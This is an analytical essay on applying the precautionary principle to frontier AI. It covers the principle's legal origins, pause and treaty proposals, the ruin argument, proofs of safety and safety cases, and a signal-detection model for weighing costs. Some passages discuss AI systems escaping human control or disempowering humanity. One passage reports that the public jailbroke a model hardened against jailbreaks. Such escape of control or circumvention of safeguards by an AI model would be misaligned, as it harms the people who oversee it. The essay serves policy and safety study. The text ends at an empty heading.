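# The precautionary principle applied to frontier AI development

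## What the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting against possible serious harm before the science is settled. The usual summary, "better safe than sorry", leaves out the questions lawyers and philosophers argue about: how bad the harm has to be, how much evidence of it is needed, what to do in response, and who has to prove what. The principle developed in environmental law, and its defenders usually start from cases in which regulators waited too long. Asbestos is a common example, used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Regulators disregarded the possibility that it damaged people's lungs because nobody had proved the link, and by the time researchers did, it was often too late to prevent the damage.

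### From West German law to the European treaties

"Precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. *Vorsorge* means foresight, or provision for the future. In *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, O'Riordan and Cameron (1994) link it to an older German legal idea of good household management, in which the individual, the economy and the state steer change together. They stress that the word also covers cost-effectiveness, a moral duty towards nature and an admission that human understanding is fallible, and that it gives the state a licence to intervene.

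West German lawmakers wrote the idea into statute in the Federal Immission Control Act of 15 March 1974, which deals with pollution and noise as they reach people, animals, soil and water. Its first section, which appears in *Federal Immissions Control Act Event* by the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, lists preventing harmful effects on the environment from arising at all among the Act's purposes. The agency's *Precautionary principle* (2021) explains what this added to older law. Under the existing duty of "danger prevention", the state must prevent damage that is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution allows the state to act sooner, while knowledge of the nature, extent, probability or cause of the damage is still incomplete. Plausible or serious indications of a risk are enough, and whoever causes the risk must then rebut them. The state's response may range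 from gathering information to banning a substance, but it must be proportionate, meaning that its burden must match the seriousness and plausibility of the harm.

Accounts differ on when the principle became official policy. The Umweltbundesamt points to a federal environmental report of 1976 and guidelines of 1986. *How coronavirus has led to the return of the precautionary principle* (Eyres, 2020) dates it to 1984, when the government presented a report to the Bundestag.

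By then the idea had already spread abroad. In 1982 the UN General Assembly adopted a World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Five years later, ministers from eight European countries and a member of the European Commission met in London for the International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (1987) they accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before anyone had "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. They called this "the principle of precautionary action" and applied it to substances that are toxic, persist for a long time and build up in living things, aiming to cut the total reaching the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. They set a stricter rule for dumping, which put the burden of proof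 on whoever wanted to dump. From January 1989, nobody was to dump material in the North Sea unless there was no practical alternative on land and the relevant international bodies were satisfied that the material posed no risk.

The best-known wording, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), is milder. Governments agreed that a state facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. States were to apply this "according to their capabilities", so poorer countries could do less.

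In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, convened a private meeting that produced a much stricter text. The 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators who met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove afterwards what had hurt them. Their statement, which SEHN published in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens to harm human health or the environment, even if some cause-and-effect relationships have not been established. It places the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity, not the public. It also calls for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

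The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 wrote the principle into European law as a basis of environmental policy but left officials and judges to define it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the fullest official attempt. It extended the principle from the environment to human, animal and plant health, and set two conditions for using it: someone must have identified potentially dangerous effects, and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, must have failed to determine the risk with sufficient certainty. Any measure should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with measures in similar fields. Officials should weigh the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, put public health before economic considerations, and revise the measure as the science develops. The Commission accepted that a total ban is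 sometimes the only possible response, but it rejected aiming for zero risk. It also declined to make a reversed burden of proof the general rule, although laws that require approval before sale already reverse it for some products, such as those that legislators consider dangerous from the outset. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, authorities can use the principle to stop the distribution of a product or order it off the market.

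### Weak, strong and super-strong

Scholars have counted more than twenty definitions of the precautionary principle, and most fall on a scale from weak to strong to super-strong. The Rio text is the model for the weak version, and the Wingspread statement for the strong version. The super-strong version follows a formula that the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder proposed in 2002.

| | Weak | Strong | Super-strong |
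|---|---|---|---|
| What harm sets it off | Serious or irreversible damage | Harm to health or the environment (Wingspread); serious harm in most other statements | Significant damage to health or the environment, now or for future generations |
| How much evidence it needs | A credible threat, short of full certainty | A threat, even with cause and effect partly unestablished | Any risk whose nature or likelihood is uncertain |
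| What follows | Cost-effective measures, without delay | The activity waits until its proponents show that it is acceptably safe | The activity stays barred until science shows that the damage will not occur |
| Whether costs count | Yes | Wingspread leaves them out | No |
| Who must prove what | Not assigned | Proponents must show acceptable safety | Proponents must show that there will be no damage |

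Under weak precaution, a government may cite expense or lack of means as a reason not to act, but it may not cite the fact that scientists still disagree. The Rio Declaration assigns no burden of proof, so those who want a measure usually have to justify it. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel reports the standard complaint that this version is true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, while strong versions are incoherent, because regulations carry risks of their own.

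The Wingspread statement is less definite than its reputation suggests. It says that measures "should" be taken, which could mean a duty regardless of expense or a good thing to do where resources allow, and it does not specify that an activity must stop in the meantime. The requirement to wait follows from the burden of proof, because proponents who must show that an activity is safe cannot begin it until they have done so. How strong their case must be is also open, since "acceptably safe" allows some remaining risk and someone has to decide how much. Blackwelder's formula sets a higher standard than criminal courts do, requiring proof that the damage will not happen.

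### The three parts of every version

Philosophers have found a common structure in the competing texts. Steel credits Neil Manson and Per Sandin with dividing the principle into a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a proposed remedy. The resulting rule is that if an activity might cause harm of kind H, and our knowledge of the link between the activity and the harm meets standard K, then we should take remedy R. Steel compares the three parts to the legs of a tripod, and specifying them gives a particular version of the principle.

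Each leg can vary a great deal. A review of Steel's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives two very different sample knowledge conditions: that precedents indicate the technology causes the effect, or that nobody has proved beyond reasonable doubt that it does not. The remedy might be to study the technology further, postpone it or ban it. In Steel's view, different contexts can call for different versions, provided that proportionality governs how the legs fit together.

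Some philosophers treat the principle as a standard of evidence or a guide to procedure rather than a rule for choosing actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the rule for action from an epistemic reading, which concerns how much evidence should be enough to believe in a danger, and a procedural reading, which concerns how to reach a decision and who takes part. The texts mix these readings. Wingspread's call for democratic participation is procedural, and the North Sea declaration's looser standard of causal proof is epistemic.

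### Frontier models and the first proposals for AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, without separate training for each job. Much of what it can do emerges from training on vast quantities of text and other data instead of being designed in, so its developer learns its abilities partly by testing it afterwards. People fear several kinds of harm from these models. Some involve misuse, such as help with making biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, or fabricated images and text that reduce trust in public information. Others would follow from ordinary use, chiefly the loss of many jobs at once. The most extreme is that humans lose control of systems more capable than themselves, which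 some researchers think could end in extinction.

Proposals to apply the principle to AI predate most of today's models. In a 2018 Project Syndicate article, Maciej Kuziemski cited a comparison of 19 major studies whose forecasts of jobs lost to automation ranged from 1.8 million to two billion. He argued that with such poor evidence and such high stakes, policymakers could not wait for science to catch up, though he did not propose that anyone stop building AI. He gave three reasons for turning to precaution: it would give weaker voices more influence in a debate dominated by corporate interests; shift the burden of responsibility to the creators of algorithms, for instance by requiring them to make automated decisions explainable; and oblige companies and governments to consider several options, which would bring up neglected matters such as environmental impact. Kuziemski cited Rio as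 his authority, but the shifted burden comes from Wingspread and does not appear in Rio's Principle 15.

### One case under each version

Suppose a company is about to train its largest model yet. Its current model already answers many practical questions about growing and altering viruses. The biologists the company has consulted disagree about what the next one will be able to do. Some expect it to guide a person with little training through the steps where most people trying to make a biological weapon fail. Others think the obstacle is laboratory skill, which text cannot supply. Nobody has traced an attack to an AI model. The company could test the model at intervals during training, which would cause a three-week delay. It could also, at modest cost, remove the most dangerous virology papers from the training data and guard the finished model against theft.

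Weak precaution allows the run to go ahead with conditions. A man-made epidemic would be serious and irreversible, so the company may not cite the biologists' disagreement as a reason for doing nothing. It has to take cost-effective measures, and the testing, filtering and security probably all qualify. A year-long halt would need its own justification, most likely from whoever was calling for it. Officials who followed the European Commission's guidelines would reach a similar result more formally. They would first commission a scientific evaluation, could make the company responsible for producing the missing evidence, and would revise the conditions once the results came in.

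Under strong precaution, the training run stays on hold until the company has shown that the model will be acceptably safe. This is difficult because the model does not exist yet. The company might train smaller models on the same data, or run a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without an AI model's help, and use the results to argue that the larger model would be acceptably safe. If the reviewers accept the argument, training begins with some risk remaining. If the biologists remain divided, the run stays on hold, and under the Wingspread wording the company's losses do not justify starting it. The company would also have to explain why a model trained without most of the biology data would not be enough.

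Super-strong precaution bars the run whatever the trial finds. If every novice failed even with the model's help, that would be good evidence that the danger is small, and it might well satisfy reviewers under strong precaution. But it could not show that no one would ever succeed.

Changing only the harm condition, the knowledge condition or the remedy can also change the verdict. Suppose a rule halts training whenever a model might contribute to mass deaths. If the knowledge condition requires a precedent, the rule never applies, because no one has traced an attack to a model. If it requires only that nobody has proved the model harmless, the rule halts this run and almost every other, including runs for models much weaker than those already on sale. The harm condition matters too. Read literally, Principle 15 concerns environmental degradation, so it might not cover a weapon that killed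 only people, whereas Wingspread's "threats of harm to human health" would cover a model whose worst fault was bad advice about medicines. If the remedy is further study instead of a halt, the company can begin training immediately, provided that it keeps testing during the run.

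## The case for halting frontier AI until it is shown to be safe

Under strong precaution, one company's training run stayed on hold until the company could show that the model would be acceptably safe. Since 2023, several groups have asked governments to impose a similar hold on every frontier developer at once. David Kyler, who directs an environmental group in the US state of Georgia, linked these campaigns to the precautionary principle in a newspaper column, *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control* (2026). He quoted the Wingspread statement on the burden of proof and described a 2023 letter calling for a pause as consistent with it.

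### What would stop, and what would restart it

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published that letter in March 2023, and more than 30,000 people signed it. The institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and president Nate Soares published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The campaign group PauseAI has a standing proposal,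 whose wording changed slightly between PauseAI (2024) and PauseAI (2025).

Three of the five set their threshold partly by training operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. Post-training is the further training a model gets after its first main phase. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend.

| Proposal | What stops | The line | What lifts the ban |
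|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | Training of stronger systems, by all laboratories | More powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, used to write shared safety protocols that outsiders audit |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | The definition above, with no technical measure | Wide agreement among scientists that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, plus strong public support |
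| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ in post-training | Open to debate; perhaps a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, controls on misuse and a monitored global project |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | The same | The same figures | No lifting clause and no end date, though officials may move the figures |
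| PauseAI | Training of general AI systems | 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 10²⁵ operations, or ability beyond GPT-4's | A guarantee of safety, plus democratic control; never, if alignment proves unsolvable |

The 2025 version of PauseAI's text replaces the comparison to GPT-4 with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

The 2023 letter came closest to weak precaution. It called for a pause of a minimum length, during which laboratories and outside experts would work out the terms for restarting. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. No such pause followed. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

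Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter, writing in TIME on 29 March 2023 that it asked for too little. He worried about the point at which AI becomes smarter than people, and argued that nobody could calculate in advance when a laboratory would reach it. The 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence has more than 70,000 signatures by the Future of Life Institute's own count. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, gave the organisers' own polling as 64% in agreement and 5% in favour of the status quo. But Yudkowsky's objection also applies to this statement. A ban on superintelligence alone lets companies go on training ever stronger models, and if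 he is right, nobody can know in advance which training run will produce one smarter than people.

The two treaty drafts deal with this by setting their limits far below the point of danger. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so they chose a limit less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times their limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares add a legal presumption that any unauthorised development above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This reverses the burden of proof, although the same draft lets a smaller run go ahead if inspectors fail to respond within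 30 days.

A cap on the computing used for training would soon stop limiting AI ability unless research were limited too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one that took 243 times as many at the start. They would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

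Scher and colleagues want the halt now and everywhere. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has said that the heads of the main AI companies want to disarm but cannot do it "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them (Fortune, 2026). Others would halt later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China make an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police its use as well as its training, which is far more intrusive. The calls in 2026 to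 pace frontier development are more modest than either proposal, since they would slow the work without making it wait for proof of safety.

### The ruin argument

Scher and colleagues argue for a halt on the grounds that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, a risk no industry would accept. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) made a more general argument that would rule out much smaller risks. They applied it to genetically modified crops, in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*.

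Advocates of a halt start with the difference between harm and ruin. A gambler who loses half his money can keep playing and may win it back, but one who loses all of it has to stop. Probability theorists call ruin an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can enter but never leave, and extinction is such a state for humanity.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This is reasonable when people survive the bad outcomes, because the good ones make up for them over time. Taleb and colleagues measure harm as the total damage over all the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so by this measure its harm is infinite, and it remains infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. No finite gain can outweigh it, however large or likely.

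A small risk of ruin becomes more dangerous when it is repeated, and someone who finds it reasonable once and survives will find it reasonable again. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With a risk of one in ten thousand, the chance of survival is 99.5% after 50 exposures but about 50% after 7,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if ruin were inevitable.

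People learn from disasters that leave survivors, so they cannot learn from one that causes human extinction. Surviving one round of Russian roulette is little evidence that the next will be safe. Doubt about the scientific models is not a reason to go ahead either. More uncertainty makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and the good ones are no use to a species that is already extinct. So whoever proposes to develop frontier AI must first show with scientific near-certainty that it is safe.

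Taleb and colleagues apply the principle only to harm that can spread through the whole system and cannot be undone. They leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management because an accident stays local. They do apply it to genetically modified crops, because the plants cross with wild relatives and nobody can then separate them. By that test, only some fears about AI qualify. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-driven unemployment, wars or engineered epidemics. The case they consider ruinous is an AI system capable enough to disempower humanity permanently.

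### Fifty generations at 1%

Suppose that each new generation of frontier models carries a 1% chance of ruin. The figure is only for illustration; nobody has measured the real one. The chance of getting through one generation is 99%, and the chance of getting through fifty is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. A risk that looks tolerable each time therefore grows to about a 40% chance of ruin over fifty generations and about 50% over 69.

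The 40% figure assumes that the risks are independent, so each generation carries a 1% risk even after everyone has survived the earlier ones. That would not hold if the generations shared a single cause of danger. For example, if there were a 1% chance that this whole way of building AI is ruinous, and the first generation would cause the catastrophe if it is, then surviving that generation would mean the later ones were safe. The total risk over fifty generations would stay at 1%.

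The assumption that risk stays constant matters just as much. If the first generation carried a 1% risk and developers learned enough from each one to halve the danger in the next, the chance of surviving all fifty would be about 98%. If the danger instead grew by a twentieth each time, because stronger models can do more damage, it would pass 10% by the last generation and the chance of survival would fall below 12%. Most of the disagreement about halting is about whether the danger will fall or rise. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to climb steeply near superintelligence, while people who favour learning by doing expect it to fall.

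The harm must also be irreversible. If a generation caused a terrible accident that people could recover from, the survivors would change what they did next, and one failure would not end the sequence of fifty trials.

### What could count as proof

A treaty could easily require developers to prove their systems are safe, but the requirement would be hard to carry out because no accepted test exists. PauseAI asks for a guarantee of safety without defining it.

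The most literal reading of "shown to be safe" is mathematical proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that testing can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. They propose having a powerful AI write software together with a proof that the software meets a written specification. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so people would need to understand only the specification and the checker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) states such guarantees relative to a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. It also accepts weaker results, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that regulators could demand such guarantees above a certain level of capability.

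According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), a proof of safety protects people only if the checker is sound, the underlying logic is consistent, the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by the word, and the mathematical description matches the system the company runs. The definition is the hardest part for frontier models, because nobody knows how to write "do not harm humans" as mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that narrower specifications would still help. Even in principle, no procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe, and some safe programs cannot be proved safe in a given system of logic. A developer would therefore have to design a model around its proof from the start, which companies do not do today. If regulators required such a proof, the halt would last until someone invented a different kind of AI.

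A safety case is a less demanding standard than proof that a system is safe. It is a structured argument, like those that engineers submit for hazardous plants, and *Safety Cases* (2024) describes several types for AI. The simplest is an argument that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe. Specialists acting as attackers list the ways someone could use the system to cause one. They then design easier tasks that any capable attacker would have to manage, and show that the model fails at them even after extra training meant to help it succeed. The argument holds only if the specialists are as inventive as real attackers and the model does not improve after release, and it weakens as models become more capable.

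Good results in safety testing may not be reassuring. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a recent effort by Zou and colleagues to make a model resist attempts to get harmful answers from it. Paid testers spent some 3,000 hours trying to break it, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the system was opened to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

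That leaves expert judgement, which the 2025 statement relies on. It does not specify how many dissenters a "broad scientific consensus" can tolerate, or who counts as a scientist. Finke looked at what ends comparable treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. Finke then graded possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but is weak evidence that the danger has passed. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness would be much better evidence, but harder for the parties to agree on. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for going on. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the term by two years or end it. This moves away from the strong precaution of the MIRI draft, in which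 the halt lasts until the danger is over, because states would have to agree to keep the halt going.

### Acceptably safe, in numbers

Defenders of strong precaution can answer the complaint that they demand the impossible by asking AI companies to meet the kind of standard used for airliners. Regulators set a tolerable rate of failure, and the manufacturer shows that its aircraft meets it, without having to prove that the aircraft cannot crash.

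*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects risk limits from other industries. In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator calls a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable, and below one in a million broadly acceptable. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell reasons that if society accepts a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, it should accept a chance of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He says present systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

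Russell's multiple implies a current risk of about one in a thousand. The same article attributes much higher estimates of catastrophic harm to the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei, 25%) and Google (Sundar Pichai, 10%). A 10% chance would be at least ten million times Russell's limit, unless Pichai meant the total risk over about a century. The gap shows how loosely people use these numbers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a much higher sample limit for a lesser harm, no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It proposes that regulators set the real limits through a democratic process, and Russell has likewise urged governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each kind of consequence.

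A numerical limit on risk fits the arithmetic of ruin better than Taleb and colleagues allow, because small risks repeated a finite number of times can add up to very little. To keep the total risk over fifty generations below 1%, each generation's risk would have to stay below about one in 5,000. At Russell's looser limit per generation, the total over fifty would be one in two million.

It is difficult to show that a model meets the limit. To be 95% confident by direct testing that a failure happens less than once in 100 million trials, a tester would need about 300 million trials without one, and nobody can test for extinction through repeated trials. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by combining the known failure rates of parts and adding backups, but AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the inside of a model. Without a way to measure the risk, a regulator with a strict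 numerical limit would still have to rely on the judgement of an expert panel, as it would if the rule required a "guarantee".

### What the argument needs

If the worst plausible outcome is a disaster that people survive, the harm is finite, however large, so the technology's benefits and the disaster's exact probability matter again. Strong precaution might still be right, but justifying it would require evidence about how likely and how bad the disaster is, which the ruin argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

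Treating ruin as infinite harm also causes trouble when both options risk ruin. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the claim that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. That reply works because poverty is not ruin. But if a halt had some chance of ending in ruin, for instance by setting off a war between nuclear powers or by leaving people without an AI system that would have stopped a ruinous pandemic, both options would carry infinite expected harm, and comparing expected harm could not settle the choice. Only the probabilities would be left to compare, and the risk from a halt would also build up over time. A 1% chance of ruin each year would amount to a 26% chance over thirty years.

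A halt must also lower the risk that developers face when they resume. If they resume after thirty years with the same 1% risk per generation, they face the same 40% cumulative risk over the next fifty generations. If safety research has cut the risk to 0.1% per generation by then, the chance of surviving fifty generations rises to about 95%. This is why Scher and colleagues talk of a halt lasting decades and of a mature field of alignment research, and why they think a five-year pause might help but would not be enough. PauseAI accepts that research may never reduce the risk enough, and in that case would make the halt permanent.

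The downsides Scher and colleagues list for their agreement are lost benefits, powers that authoritarian governments could abuse, loss of the American lead in AI, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses to industry and financial markets. They judge all of these smaller than the danger of continuing the AI race, and none appears ruinous. It is less clear whether enforcement could be ruinous, because both treaty drafts allow states, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack facilities where someone is building superintelligence, including in countries that never signed. Taleb and colleagues would probably be uneasy about this. They favour removing the activity that creates a threat, as stopping a training run does, and warn that adding interventions to prevent harm can create the risks that people want to avoid.

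## The case for cost-effective precaution under uncertainty

The ruin argument rules out comparing costs because it treats one of them as infinite. Weak precaution keeps the comparison, because the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures. This requires estimating what a measure costs and what it prevents while the science is unsettled, and the Declaration offers no method for doing so. The economist Kaivanto (2025) proposes a method in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, an unrefereed working paper. It applies signal detection theory, the statistical theory of telling a signal from noise, to decisions about new technology, and to AI in particular.

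### Two mistakes and their costs

An official deciding whether to restrict a technology can make two mistakes: restricting one that would have done no serious harm (a false alarm), or failing to restrict one that does serious harm (a missed harm). Unless the evidence improves, any rule that makes one mistake rarer makes the other more common.

Scientific convention guards mainly against false alarms. In many disciplines, researchers call a result significant only if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 5% of the time, and they use the same threshold whatever is at stake. Kaivanto and Kwon, in *The precautionary principle as a heuristic patch*, think this suits policy badly because a fixed threshold ignores how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and they see the precautionary principle as a way to correct this. Kaivanto adds that nobody would need the principle if scientists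 and officials worked with probabilities and weighed them by their consequences.

The extra cost of a false alarm, *F*, is what society loses by restricting a harmless technology, minus what it would have lost by leaving that technology alone. For AI, this would mostly be lost benefits, such as medicines that arrive late. The extra cost of a missed harm, *M*, is what society loses by leaving a harmful technology alone, minus what it would have lost by restricting it, so *M* counts only the damage that restriction would have prevented. Kaivanto wants both figures to cover all of society, including later generations.

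### From a test result to a decision

The calculation starts with an evidence score, *x*, which summarizes the result of the best available test. For the company about to train its largest model, *x* might measure how much better novices do at harmless laboratory tasks when an AI model helps them. On a scale where harmless technologies score 0 on average and chance variation has a standard deviation of 1, harmful technologies score *d′* on average.

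This *d′* (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well current science can tell a harmful technology from a harmless one. At 0, the test is no better than a coin toss. At 1, a harmful technology outscores a harmless one 76% of the time, and at 2, 92% of the time. *d′* falls when measurements are imprecise or when researchers with a stake in the result game the research.

The regulator also needs a prior probability of harm, meaning the chance it would give before seeing the score. Once the score is in, restriction is the cheaper choice if

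P(harmful, given *x*) × *M* > P(harmless, given *x*) × *F*.

If the scores of both kinds of technology follow bell curves of the same width, a score of *x* multiplies the prior odds of harm by e^(*d′x* − *d′*²/2). Putting this into the inequality and solving for *x* gives Kaivanto's cutoff, the score above which the regulator should intervene:

x* = (1/*d′*) × [ln(*F*/*M*) + ln(P(harmless)/P(harmful)) + *d′*²/2]

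Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the probabilities are priors. A lower cutoff means weaker evidence is enough. The cutoff falls as missed harms become worse relative to false alarms and as the prior probability of harm rises. If the two mistakes are equally bad and harm is as likely as not, the first two terms vanish and the cutoff is *d′*/2, halfway between the two averages.

### Working it with a 5% prior

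Kaivanto gives no figures for AI, so the figures below are illustrative, calculated from the formula with invented inputs. The first calculation uses *d′* = 1 and a 5% prior probability of harm.

Suppose first that a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The three terms are −2.30, 2.94 and 0.5, so the cutoff is 1.14. The regulator should wait for evidence and restrict the technology only if it scores slightly higher than the average harmful one. This rule restricts 44% of harmful technologies and 13% of harmless ones. A lower cutoff would catch more harmful technologies, but harmless ones are 19 times as common, so the added false alarms would outweigh the harms prevented.

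If a missed harm is a thousand times as bad, the first term becomes −6.91 and the cutoff drops to −3.46. Even among harmless technologies, 99.97% score above it. The test has almost no chance of changing the decision, so there is no reason to wait for the result before adopting the measure. The regulator then acts without knowing whether the technology is harmful, as the Rio text requires.

The 5% significance convention would put the cutoff at 1.64 in both cases. With *d′* = 1, it would miss 74% of harmful technologies, however much damage each did. This is a fair answer to the complaint that weak precaution is trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty. Officials who wait for a significant result demand much less than certainty, and in the second case they would still be making a very serious mistake.

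Kaivanto also defines when a regulator can act without waiting. Each cutoff can be plotted as a point showing the share of harmless technologies it restricts against the share of harmful ones. A regulator who restricts everything is at the corner (1, 1). In Kaivanto's illustration, a cutoff is close enough to that corner if its point lies within 0.004 of it, which leaves less than a 0.4% chance that any test result would lead the regulator to hold off. With *d′* = 1 and a 5% prior, that means a cutoff of −2.65 or lower, which requires a missed harm to cost at least about 440 times as much as a false alarm. Even with a much looser threshold of 0.05, a missed harm would still have to cost about 160 times as much.

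The opposite corner, (0, 0), represents a regulator who restricts nothing. Kaivanto identifies it with the weak form of the innovation principle, an industry-backed counterpart to precaution under which officials must consider the harm their rules do to innovation. Given the same inputs, the regulator should permit the technology without waiting once a false alarm is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a missed harm. Between the two corners, the decision depends on the evidence. Neither weak precaution nor the weak innovation principle assigns the burden of proof, and an official can follow both because the same formula produces them and they never apply to the same case.

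How wide the middle range is depends on the science. The table keeps the 5% prior and the 0.004 test.

| *d′* | How often a harmful technology outscores a harmless one | Restrict without waiting if *F*:*M* is below | Permit without waiting if *F*:*M* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1:19 | 1:19 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 1:33 | 1:11 |
| 1 | 76% | 1:440 | 1.2:1 |
| 2 | 92% | 1:28,000 | 78:1 |

The top row has no middle range. Somebody who puts the costs at 1:30 would ban the technology, somebody who puts them at 1:10 would permit it, and no available experiment could resolve their disagreement. Kaivanto concludes that if the public stops trusting research on AI risk, *d′* is zero for the public, and society splits according to which mistake each group fears more, even if nobody holds extreme values.

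### Why the measure has to come first

Both *F* and *M* depend on the measure the regulator proposes. A government therefore cannot decide whether precaution is warranted before considering specific measures, although much of the writing on the principle takes the questions in that order.

The ratio of cost to damage prevented can change what the company should do. Suppose that a harmful model would do damage worth 1,000, and that a package of testing, data filtering and security would cost 1 and prevent half of it. The ratio is then 1:500, the cutoff is −2.77, and the company should adopt the package now. A year-long halt might prevent all the damage but cost 100, because customers and staff would leave. That ratio is 1:10, so the company should halt only if the score is above 1.14. The biologists are just as divided in both cases, and the prior is the same.

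When several measures pass the test for immediate action, Kaivanto would have the regulator compare their full costs and benefits and adopt the one with the largest net benefit. Combinations need their own estimates, because two measures together may cost more, or prevent less harm, than the sum of their separate estimates. A government that asks only whether to allow frontier AI does not compare measures in this way. According to the OECD's *The PP and innovation*, people tend to use the precautionary principle for such yes-or-no decisions when they invoke it at a high level.

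A precaution can also do harm. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to protect the ozone layer, manufacturers replaced them with gases that did little or no damage to ozone. Some of the substitutes were toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The substitutes also contributed to global warming. In Kaivanto's calculation, such side effects raise the cost of a false alarm and reduce what a correct restriction saves. Suppose that removing the virology papers made the company's model less useful to vaccine researchers, at a cost of 1. *F* would double to 2 and *M* would fall to 499, so the ratio would be about 1:250. The package would no longer qualify for immediate adoption, though almost any test result would still justify it.

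### Why infinite costs break the calculation

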